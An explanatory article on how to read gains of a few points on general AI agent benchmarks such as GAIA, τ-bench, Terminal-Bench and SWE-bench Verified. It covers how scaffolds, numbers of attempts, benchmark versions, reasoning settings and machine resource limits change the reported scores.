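# Interpreting gains of a few points on general AI agent benchmarks

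## How a general agent benchmark produces a score

A general agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks from several kinds of work, such as web research, office software, customer service and command-line programming. Developers use it to measure how often an AI agent finishes a job without help. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act in steps through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent completes. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and the new model often leads its predecessor or rivals by only two to five percentage points.

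Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5.2 model on 9 November 2026 with a table of scores for its own and competing models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that the Claude models led on most rows, but that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead on a test of business automation, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, identified the test as AutomationBench and noted that Anthropic made all the measurements in the table itself. AutomationBench comes from the workflow software company Zapier, and its tasks can span a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging platform. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, explain that the agent has to find the right software interfaces, follow a policy document and write correct data into each system.

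The two models' scores differ by 2.5 percentage points, which is 4.9% of the lower score, 51.4. "A gain of 2.5 points" and "a 5% improvement" can therefore both describe the same pair of scores.

A manager choosing a model to process invoices or support tickets would want to know whether Carbon will finish more of that work. The 2.5 points might also come from luck on a few tasks, a fault in the grading or a difference in how the two models ran. The last is plausible because, according to Franzen, Fable ran at a very high reasoning-effort setting and Carbon at a medium one on a coding test in the same table. To judge these explanations, the manager needs to know something about how the percentage is produced.

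### One question from prompt to verdict

GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, has one of the simplest grading rules. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a question about a fast-food chain. The agent receives an Excel file of sales by menu item and must report total food sales, excluding drinks, in US dollars with two decimal places. With every question, the agent also receives a standing instruction, the system prompt, to report its thoughts and finish with a final answer in a set format: a number, a few words or a comma-separated list.

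The agent in the example is GPT-4 with a code interpreter. A language model only produces text, so GPT-4 cannot open the spreadsheet directly. It writes a few lines of Python that load the file, and the software around it runs them. GPT-4 then writes code that adds up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, leaving out soda. It formats the sum and gives $89706.00 as its final answer.

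The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts and tools, manages the model's memory of earlier steps and decides when to stop. Changing the scaffold changes the agent, even if the model stays the same. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, actions and tool results on one task. Here it consists of the question, the pieces of Python, the interpreter's output and the last line with the answer.

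The grader is the procedure that decides whether the agent completed the task. In GAIA it is a short program that compares the agent's final answer with a stored correct one, in this case 89706.00. Mialon and colleagues call the rule a "quasi exact match" because the program first converts the answer to a standard form, which depends on whether the stored answer is a number, a string or a list. The grader therefore recorded a pass even though the agent had put a dollar sign in front of its number.

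Nothing else in the trajectory affects the verdict. Teams submitting to GAIA's official leaderboard send a file with one answer per question and may omit the reasoning. An agent that guessed the total correctly would therefore pass, while one that chose the right columns but mistyped a digit would fail, because there is no partial credit. A run is complete once the agent has gone through all the questions, and its score is the number of passes divided by the number of questions.

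### The design of GAIA

Mialon and colleagues wrote 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. Human respondents answered 92% of them correctly, taking from about 6 minutes on the simplest questions to 17 on the most complex. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% at the time. The designers wanted short, factual and unique answers so that a program could check them. They also wanted answers that do not appear in plain text on the internet, so that a model could not recall them.

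The questions fall into three levels, according to the number of steps and tools that the human annotators needed:

- Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than five steps. One asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (answer: 90).
- Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and combine tools. In one, the agent sees a picture of a pint of ice cream and must work out how far its butterfat content lies above or below the federal standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020 (answer: +4.6).
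- Level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools. One starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts, asks which member of the smaller-looking one's astronaut group spent the least time in space, and wants that person's surname and minutes in space (answer: White; 5876).

All three count equally in the overall score. GAIA also leans toward web browsing, which 355 of the 466 questions, about three quarters, need by the annotators' account. About a third need coding, and somewhat fewer involve images or other media. Agents never have to do more on a website than click, so no question requires them to book, post or upload anything. A gain on GAIA is therefore mostly evidence that an agent has become better at finding and combining information.

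The designers published some of the questions with their answers as a validation set, on which developers can test their agents, and kept the answers to the other 300 secret for the leaderboard. The paper reports 166 public questions, but the validation set now in use has 165.

### Benchmarks that check the result of an action

When an agent's job is to change something, such as a customer's flight booking, checking the result is a better test than checking a short answer. Shunyu Yao and colleagues built τ-bench in 2024 to check results in this way. The agent plays a service representative for an airline or a shop, with a policy document and tools that read and alter a database. A second language model plays the customer, following a written scenario that the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced,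 and on some tasks also checks that the agent gave the customer certain facts. If the policy forbids the change the customer wants, the database should be unaltered. The simulated customer's wording varies, so the agent doesn't get exactly the same conversation each time it attempts a task.

Its successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. To fix a phone connection, the agent may have to guide the customer through changing the phone's settings. The grader checks whether the phone works at the end.

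OSWorld applies the same principle to a desktop computer. The agent sees the screen of a virtual machine and uses a mouse and keyboard to do tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Each task has its own script, which checks the files, settings or application state the agent leaves behind. OSWorld-Verified is a later version in which the developers fixed faulty tasks.

AutomationBench belongs to this family. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, its tasks come from six business functions and use 47 tools, and they are scored by checking the final state against fixed criteria, with no language model as judge. Those criteria can be turned into a percentage in more than one way. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) introduced a separate leaderboard on 657 private tasks, where the headline number is the share of objectives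 that a model completes without violating any guardrail. Zapier's own leaderboard uses a different headline number, so 50% on one need not mean the same as 50% on the other.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. For each attempt, the software sets up a new container, which is an isolated Linux environment, and gives the agent an instruction, such as to build a program or recover some data. According to Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page that tracks results, the tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, security, data science and system administration. Epoch AI, a research group, says that each task in an earlier version has a human-verified reference solution, but that a suite of test cases grades the agent's work, so any solution that passes the tests counts, even if it differs from the reference.

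SWE-bench Verified also uses tests, but covers only programming. Its 500 tasks are real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code from before the fix and has to change it to solve the problem. The grader then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. Researchers have studied this benchmark more closely than most general ones, and much of the evidence about what can go wrong comes from it. Their findings about weak tests apply most directly to Terminal-Bench, which grades in the same way, and less to GAIA, where the grader never runs the agent's work.

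The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, is a shared system for running existing benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used it to run 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks cover web navigation, coding, science and customer service, and include GAIA, the airline part of τ-bench and a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. HAL accepts any scaffold with a minimal standard interface, spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines and records the cost and trajectory of each attempt. A shared system was needed because, in the published results the team collected, four or more of these models had been tested in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

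### What one task is worth

The number of tasks determines the smallest amount a score can change. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, passing one more task raises the score by one point. Most agent benchmarks have about 100 tasks or a few times more, because each task needs its own environment and grader, and an attempt can take hours.

| Benchmark | Domain | Tasks | What the grader checks | One task, in points |
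|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, validation set | Web research, files, calculation | 165 | Short answer, with public solutions | 0.6 |
| GAIA, test set | Same | 300 | Short answer, with hidden solutions | 0.3 |
| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | 50 | Final database | 2.0 |
| τ-bench, retail | Customer service | 115 | Final database | 0.9 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Technical support | 114 | Final state of account and phone | 0.9 |
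| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 369 | Final state of the computer | 0.3 |
| AutomationBench, private set | Business workflows | 657 | Final state of the applications | 0.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 89 | Tests in a container | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 66 | Tests in a container | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 500 | Project tests | 0.2 |

A three-point gain means solving five more questions on GAIA's validation set or fifteen more problem reports on SWE-bench Verified. A single run on the airline part of τ-bench cannot produce a three-point gain, because the score moves in steps of two points. The 2.5-point difference between Carbon and Fable 5.2 would be about 16 tasks on a pass-or-fail test with 657 tasks. How much a given score varies by chance is a separate calculation, but it also depends heavily on the number of tasks.

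The top two entries on HAL's results page for GAIA, *GAIA Benchmark*, differ by one question out of 165. Both are 2025 models run in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4 answered 107 questions correctly (64.85%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 106 (64.24%). Opus 4 answered two more than Sonnet at Level 1 and three more at Level 2, but four fewer of the 26 at Level 3, the hardest level. Its run cost $666, against $122 for Sonnet's. A reader who saw only the ranking would probably not guess that Sonnet did better on the hardest questions at less than a fifth of the price.

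Many benchmarks reduce the role of luck by giving the agent several attempts at each task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* notes that Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows five. The usual score is then pass@1, the probability that an agent completes a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks. With *n* tasks, *k* attempts at each and *c*ᵢ successes on task *i*, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/*n*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ / *k*)

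Suppose an agent solves 60 of the 89 tasks every time, another 20 in two out of five attempts, and the remaining nine never. Its pass@1 is (60 + 20 × 0.4) / 89, or 76.4%. An agent that always solves the same 68 tasks and always fails the other 21 has the same score. The two agents differ on pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* do. For the first agent, the observed pass@5 is 89.9% and pass^5 is 67.4%. For the second, both are 76.4%. An announcement that compares one company's pass@5 with another's pass@1 can therefore show a gain of many points even when their agents perform equally well.

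### When a pass means what it should

The score is calculated as if every verdict by the grader were correct. A higher score indicates a more able agent only if the tasks and the grader are both sound, and researchers use separate terms for these two requirements.

Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the task should test. The GAIA question about the clinical trial should test whether an agent can find a record on the web. But a model that has memorised the figure can answer without searching, and a competent searcher may fail if the website has since removed the record. Mialon and colleagues accept some looseness here. They do not prescribe tools, and they allow that one model may recall evidence that another would look up.

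Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict correctly shows whether the agent completed the task. A grader can err by accepting a wrong result (a false pass) or rejecting a right one (a false fail). Different types of grader are prone to different errors. Answer matching can reject a correct name because the agent abbreviated it. A test suite can accept a program with a bug that no test reaches. A check of the final database does not show whether the agent lied to the customer, unless the designers added a check for that. These errors matter most for a small gain when they favour one of the two agents being compared, for example because it has learned the expected answer format better.

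### Where the top scores stood in late 2026

By mid-2026 the best agents were scoring close to the maximum on several of these tests. The top entry on GAIA's official leaderboard, from June, scored 93.36% on the hidden test set, slightly above the human figure of 92%. That entry, an agent from CustomGPT.ai, combines four different models, so its score does not reflect any one model alone. The organisers list only each agent's best run, and they have closed the leaderboard for the validation set because it was "no longer informative".

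R&D World (2026) compiled the scores that Anthropic published in June for its Claude 5 generation. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, scored 95.0%. On OSWorld-Verified, both scored 85.0%, which is 1.6 points above the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 but 0.4 points below Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released two months before. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first with 83.4% and Fable 5 second with 83.1%, each plus or minus about two points. Both results used the companies' own scaffolds. In Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, Fable 5 scores 80.4%, so the choice of scaffold changed its score by 2.7 points, nine times the gap between first and second place.

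Benchmark developers have responded with harder editions, on which scores are much lower. When Terminal-Bench released version 3.0 with 74 new tasks, the top two agents scored 34.4% and 33.8%. That gap is less than half a task, which is possible only because the score averages over repeated attempts. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, including some that every current leading model solved on every attempt, and repaired 19 others. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, the best AutomationBench score in Anthropic's comparison was still Carbon's 53.9%.

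Some announcements instead quote a composite index, which averages several benchmarks. Whether a model shows a gain can depend on which index is chosen. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on its general index but gives the two models the same score on its index for coding agents.

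## Checking that two scores come from the same test

Claude Opus 4.8 has at least four published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, it scores 74.6% with the maintainers' own scaffold, Terminus 2, and 78.9% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic got 82.7% with a third scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, according to a chart in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek listed Opus 4.8 at 85.0% when it released an update of its V4 Flash model in July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Realist. V4 Flash scored 82.7%, which is 2.3 points below Opus 4.8 in DeepSeek's table but 3.8 points above Opus 4.8's leaderboard score with Claude Code.

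The difference between two scores measures a difference between two models only if the rest of the test is the same. Both models need the same version of the benchmark and the same tasks, scaffold, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts, and the results of those attempts need to be combined in the same way. On τ-bench and other tests with a simulated customer, both runs also need to use the same model as the customer, because Epoch AI points out that this choice can change scores considerably.

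### Questions and attempts

A GAIA result from February 2025 shows how much the number of attempts matters. OpenAI's *introducing deep research* announced Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and gave its GAIA score as 67.36%, 3.7 points above the previous best entry's 63.64%. The agent had one attempt at each question, as it does when a user asks it something once. The same table also lists a score of 72.57%, for which the agent made 64 attempts at each question. Counting the most common answer from 64 attempts increased the lead from 3.7 points to 8.9, although the model was the same.

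OpenAI evidently used the validation set, since its scores for the three levels average to 67.36% when weighted by that set's 53, 86 and 26 questions. Steel.dev, a company that keeps its own copy of the GAIA rankings, lists both Deep Research scores with entries from the official leaderboard, where agents answered the 300 questions in the test set. A reader who subtracts one score in that list from another may be comparing results on different sets of questions.

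Leaving out some of the questions can also raise a score. Without the 26 Level 3 questions, Deep Research's one-attempt score would be 71.1%, which is 3.7 points higher for the same answers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solved 70% of those 477 tasks could have scored anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

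### Terminal-Bench's versions

A benchmark can keep its name while its tasks change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated checks and a language model as judge, and found defects in 28 of them. They describe three ways agent benchmarks go wrong: instructions that specify too much, graders that check too little, and environments that change after the benchmark's release because outside software changes. The repaired tasks became part of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

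Across 19 agents, scores on version 2.1 were up to 12 points higher than on 2.0. A developer who compares a new agent's 2.1 score with an older agent's 2.0 score could therefore find a large gain even if the two agents are identical.

The order of the agents hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. This supports the broad ranking, but it is weak evidence that agents with adjacent ranks kept their order. Even if 18 of the 19 agents had swapped places with the agent next to them, the correlation would have been 0.984. An agent that led another by two points on version 2.0 might well trail it on 2.1.

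The harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 changed the gaps between models as well as their scores. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0 when both run in Claude Code. A gap on one version can't be converted into a gap on the other, and the same improvement can produce a five-point gain on an easier version and a much larger gain on a harder one.

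Besides repairing and removing tasks, Terminal-Bench's maintainers gave agents eight hours for each task in version 4.0. They also introduced a rule for version numbers. If the first number changes, evaluators have to run the agents again, because the tasks or the agents' working conditions are different. If the second changes, they can keep the agents' work but have to grade it again. If only the third changes, old scores remain valid, so two scores are comparable when the first two numbers match. The rule is more recent than version 2.1, so it doesn't apply to the change from 2.0 to 2.1.

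### One model in several scaffolds

On the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranges from 4 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap is 15 points across four scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-5 scores 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. *Harness Effect* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 cases from nine agent benchmarks in which the same model ran in two scaffolds, and reports a median gap of 15.6 points.

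These comparisons are observational, drawn from results that different people produced for different purposes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a controlled comparison. Vats and Golev ran two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate collection of command-line tasks, in three open-source scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. The prompts were nearly identical, and every attempt had a 15-minute limit.

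Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in each of the other two. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the others. With 50 tasks and a single run, even the largest gap, 8 points, has a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different counts for MiniMax, 17 solved tasks in Goose and 22 in OpenCode, which would make the gap 10 points. The difference in token use was far clearer, as OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

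Observational spans can be larger than controlled ones for several reasons. Submitters to a leaderboard choose their own reasoning effort, scaffold version and date, so two entries for the same model usually differ in more than the scaffold. A company may have tuned its own product for weeks, while a competing entry uses default settings. Scores also depend on how well the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

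Chance also widens a span, because the highest score tends to come from a lucky run and the lowest from an unlucky one. Liu and Han cite earlier work that found a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points across repeated runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified. If four equally good scaffolds each had one run, the best and worst scores would differ by about three points on average. That is as large as many announced gains, but it cannot explain a span of 15 or 22 points.

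Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of repeating the same run. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then reran many of the same combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating the run with nothing changed. Replacing the model altered 26%.

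Most of the score differences were small. On the 445 remaining tasks that could be scored, Liu and Han compared four models in each pair of scaffolds. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than five points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

There were exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, but less than two points above it on the other 445.

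### Scaffolds on general benchmarks

The differences are small on SWE-benchVerified, but they are not reliably small on tests with several domains. On GAIA they are often much larger. Liu and Han found equally small differences on 400 spreadsheet tasks, but they tested only one model.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the Level 1 and Level 2 validation questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third required the model to write a complete plan before using any tools.

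The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was only 4 points for GPT-5.5 at Level 1. For Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2, it was 28 points after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault. ReAct scored 56% and the planner-actor-rater design scored 84%. But the ReAct agent also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor, so the 28-point gap reflects differences in both tools and scaffold structure.

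The other two scaffolds had identical tools, but their scores could still differ widely. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at Level 2, planning first scored 86.0% and the planner-actor-rater design scored 75.2%. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows in several languages, reports similarly mixed results. Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores stayed within one point across four scaffolds.

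Liu and Han's results probably differ in part because their three scaffolds are mature products that all let the model run commands on the computer. An agent can do much of the work on programming tasks with that one tool. Web research depends more on how an agent searches, reads pages and keeps track of what it has found.

A score gap between two scaffolds sometimes comes from another limit, such as the time allowed per task. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score by up to 29.9 points. Terminus 2 was slower and had been running out of time, so the gap closed when they gave the agents more time per task.

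*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model, provided the models are of similar ability. Liu and Han found that a new model changed twice as many outcomes as a new scaffold, but this does not contradict the argument because their models differed widely in ability, solving from about 11 to 37 of 45 tasks. If two leading models score three points apart, a scaffold effect of five points is enough to reverse their order, and the evidence does not provide a general correction for it.

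### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act, and a higher setting does not always give a better score. Kapoor and colleagues compared a lower and a higher setting for four models, with the scaffold and benchmark fixed each time. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so one cannot assume that a model tested at medium effort would have scored a few points more at a higher setting.

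The four models date from 2025, and the higher setting for the three Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about how much a very high setting helps a 2026 model. It does show that a reader cannot safely guess whether a higher setting will raise or lower a score.

The scaffold may even determine whether a change raises or lowers a score. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for a small Qwen model, its score on the 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. Each increase amounts to one or two tasks, so both may be due to chance.

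Some products run several agents at once instead of only reasoning for longer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 91.9% in its "Ultra" mode, in which the model delegates work to subagents. R&D World's chart lists the two scores separately. A company that compared its old model in ordinary mode with its new model in multi-agent mode could report a three-point gain that came from the mode alone.

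### Copied scores and missing details

Comparison tables in launch announcements often contain results from several tests. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced the scores that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published within one week in September 2026. Google ran its own model but took most of its competitors' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. It reported 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a figure from an Anthropic announcement, while Meta's table gave the same model 68.3%. A competitor that scored 72% would be 3.4 points behind Opus 5 by the first figure and 3.7 points ahead by the second.

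The discrepancy on AutomationBench was larger. Anthropic listed Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%, while Meta listed them at 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. Different ways of turning AutomationBench's criteria into a percentage could explain some of this, and Marie also mentions different benchmark revisions, tools and budgets.

Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the source is clear and the test is the same. The risk is that a company searches for the best configuration of its new model and compares the result with an older, less carefully tuned run of a competitor's model.

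Even when one company controls both tests, a new model's score often can't be compared directly with its predecessor's. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, checked 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, from seven companies. They counted a result as comparable if the card for the previous flagship model reported a score on the same benchmark, with the same version, subset and scaffold. Only about a third of the agentic results in a card met that standard, partly because companies move to new benchmarks, which can be sensible when the old ones become too easy. For the other two thirds, a reader cannot calculate the gain by subtracting the score in the previous card.

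Even the papers that introduce benchmarks omit many of the details needed to check this. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the scaffolds differed but could not tell whether the scores were comparable.

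They then rated benchmark papers on whether they disclosed five kinds of information: the benchmark's identity, the scaffold, the model's settings, the cost and the causes of failure. Each was scored as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older, non-agent benchmarks. The GAIA paper scored 0.20. None of the eight agent benchmark papers reported what it cost to run the agents. One person did all the scoring, so another rater might have scored some items differently. A low rating means that details are missing and doesn't imply that the experiment was poor.

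Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template for reporting a result. The template includes the settings already discussed, the exact versions of the scaffold and grader, the maximum number of steps and the date of the run. The date matters because a provider can replace the model offered under an existing name without telling users.

### The same scaffold or the best scaffold

According to Epoch AI, evaluators who want to compare models can run them all in one standard scaffold, but those who want to know what the best available agents can do should run each model in a leading product, such as Claude Code. Terminal-Bench 2.1's maintainers did both for six models, with five attempts at each task.

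| Model | Developer's own scaffold | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

GPT-5.5 scores 0.3 points higher than Fable 5 when each runs in its developer's product, but 2.2 points lower in Terminus 2. The reversal is larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 4.4 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro in Google's scaffold but 4.1 points lower in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of between two and three points, so neither difference is reliable on its own. Still, whether an announcement reported a gain or a loss would depend on which scaffold's scores it used.

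A standard scaffold keeps the prompts and tools constant, but it may suit some models better than others. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Making either scaffold the standard would have favoured one company's models. A general-purpose scaffold can also understate what models can do. On the reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, a specialised scaffold beat the general one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

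Running each model in its best scaffold avoids this problem, but then the result also depends on how much work went into each scaffold. Epoch AI warns that a scaffold adapted to each model may also end up tuned to the benchmark. A company usually knows its own agent better than a competitor's and has more time to work on it.

For a business choosing between two products that it will use as they come, comparing each model in its own scaffold is more useful. If the business has built its own scaffold, testing both models in that scaffold is better than relying on either column of the table. Showing that a new model is more capable than the old one requires testing both in the same scaffold, preferably in more than one. When a company releases a new model and a new scaffold together, running the old model in the new scaffold shows how much of the gain comes from the software around the model.

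## Checking the machines and the evaluation software

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks in the same scaffold and still get different scores if they run the agent on different machines. In one Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the installation uses it up and the system kills the container before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

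The example comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which reports an experiment on how much these limits change a score.

### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the amount it reserves for a container and another for the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computer cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's scores also differed from those on the official leaderboard, whose maintainers used a provider that lets containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

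Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no limit. Infrastructure errors, which are failures of the machines rather than the agent, fell at every step. They affected 5.8% of attempts under strict limits, 2.1% at three times the recommended amount and 0.5% with no limit.

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended amount changed the score by no more than chance would often produce (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution when it hit the limit. With no limit, however, the score was 6 points higher than under strict limits, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

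Almost 4 of those 6 points came between three times the recommended resources and no limit, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use methods that fail on a smaller machine, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. Extra resources made the test more reliable up to three times the recommended amount, and easier beyond that.

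Anthropic therefore recommends specifying the reserved amount and the kill limit separately, and choosing them so that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each and up to five times the baseline memory. The score again rose with memory, but by only 1.54 points. The smaller effect is unsurprising, since SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

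### What the three-point advice rests on

As a rule of thumb, Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench scores varied by just under 2 points across the moderate resource settings. Anthropic uses a simple binomial calculation to estimate random error at 1 to 2 points, which adds to the variation from resource settings because the two have different causes.

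The experiment found no detectable change at moderate settings, but it could have missed a true difference of one or two points, and many announced gains are hardly larger than that. Even a gap of more than 3 points could come from the settings, because scores under the most and least generous settings differed by 6 points.

The advice is based on tests of Claude models on two coding benchmarks. The effect had the same direction but a different size in other Anthropic models, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

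It also comes from a version of Terminal-Bench with known faults. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had resource budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Version 2.1 raised those budgets, so resource limits probably matter less there. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers applied Anthropic's method to every task. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results. A three-point gap on version 4.0 is therefore less likely to come from the machines, if both evaluators kept to those limits.

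How well the advice applies to benchmarks with several domains depends on what the agent does in them. A τ-bench agent mostly sends short requests to a database, so extra memory should hardly matter. The work on GAIA is usually light too, although a slow connection could hurt the agent's performance. On OSWorld, an overloaded host might not open a window before the agent takes its next screenshot. Anthropic tested none of these benchmarks, so the 3-point figure is at best a starting point for them.

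### Some models gain more than others

If generous limits raised every score equally, they would not affect a comparison between models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) provides an independent test of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers ran 13 models in one scaffold, with five attempts at each task, once under the benchmark's memory and time limits and once without them. Six of the models show the range of results:

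| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.3 scores about one point higher than Opus 4.6 with limits and about two and a half points lower without them. Each score has a margin of error of roughly four points, so either difference could be due to chance.

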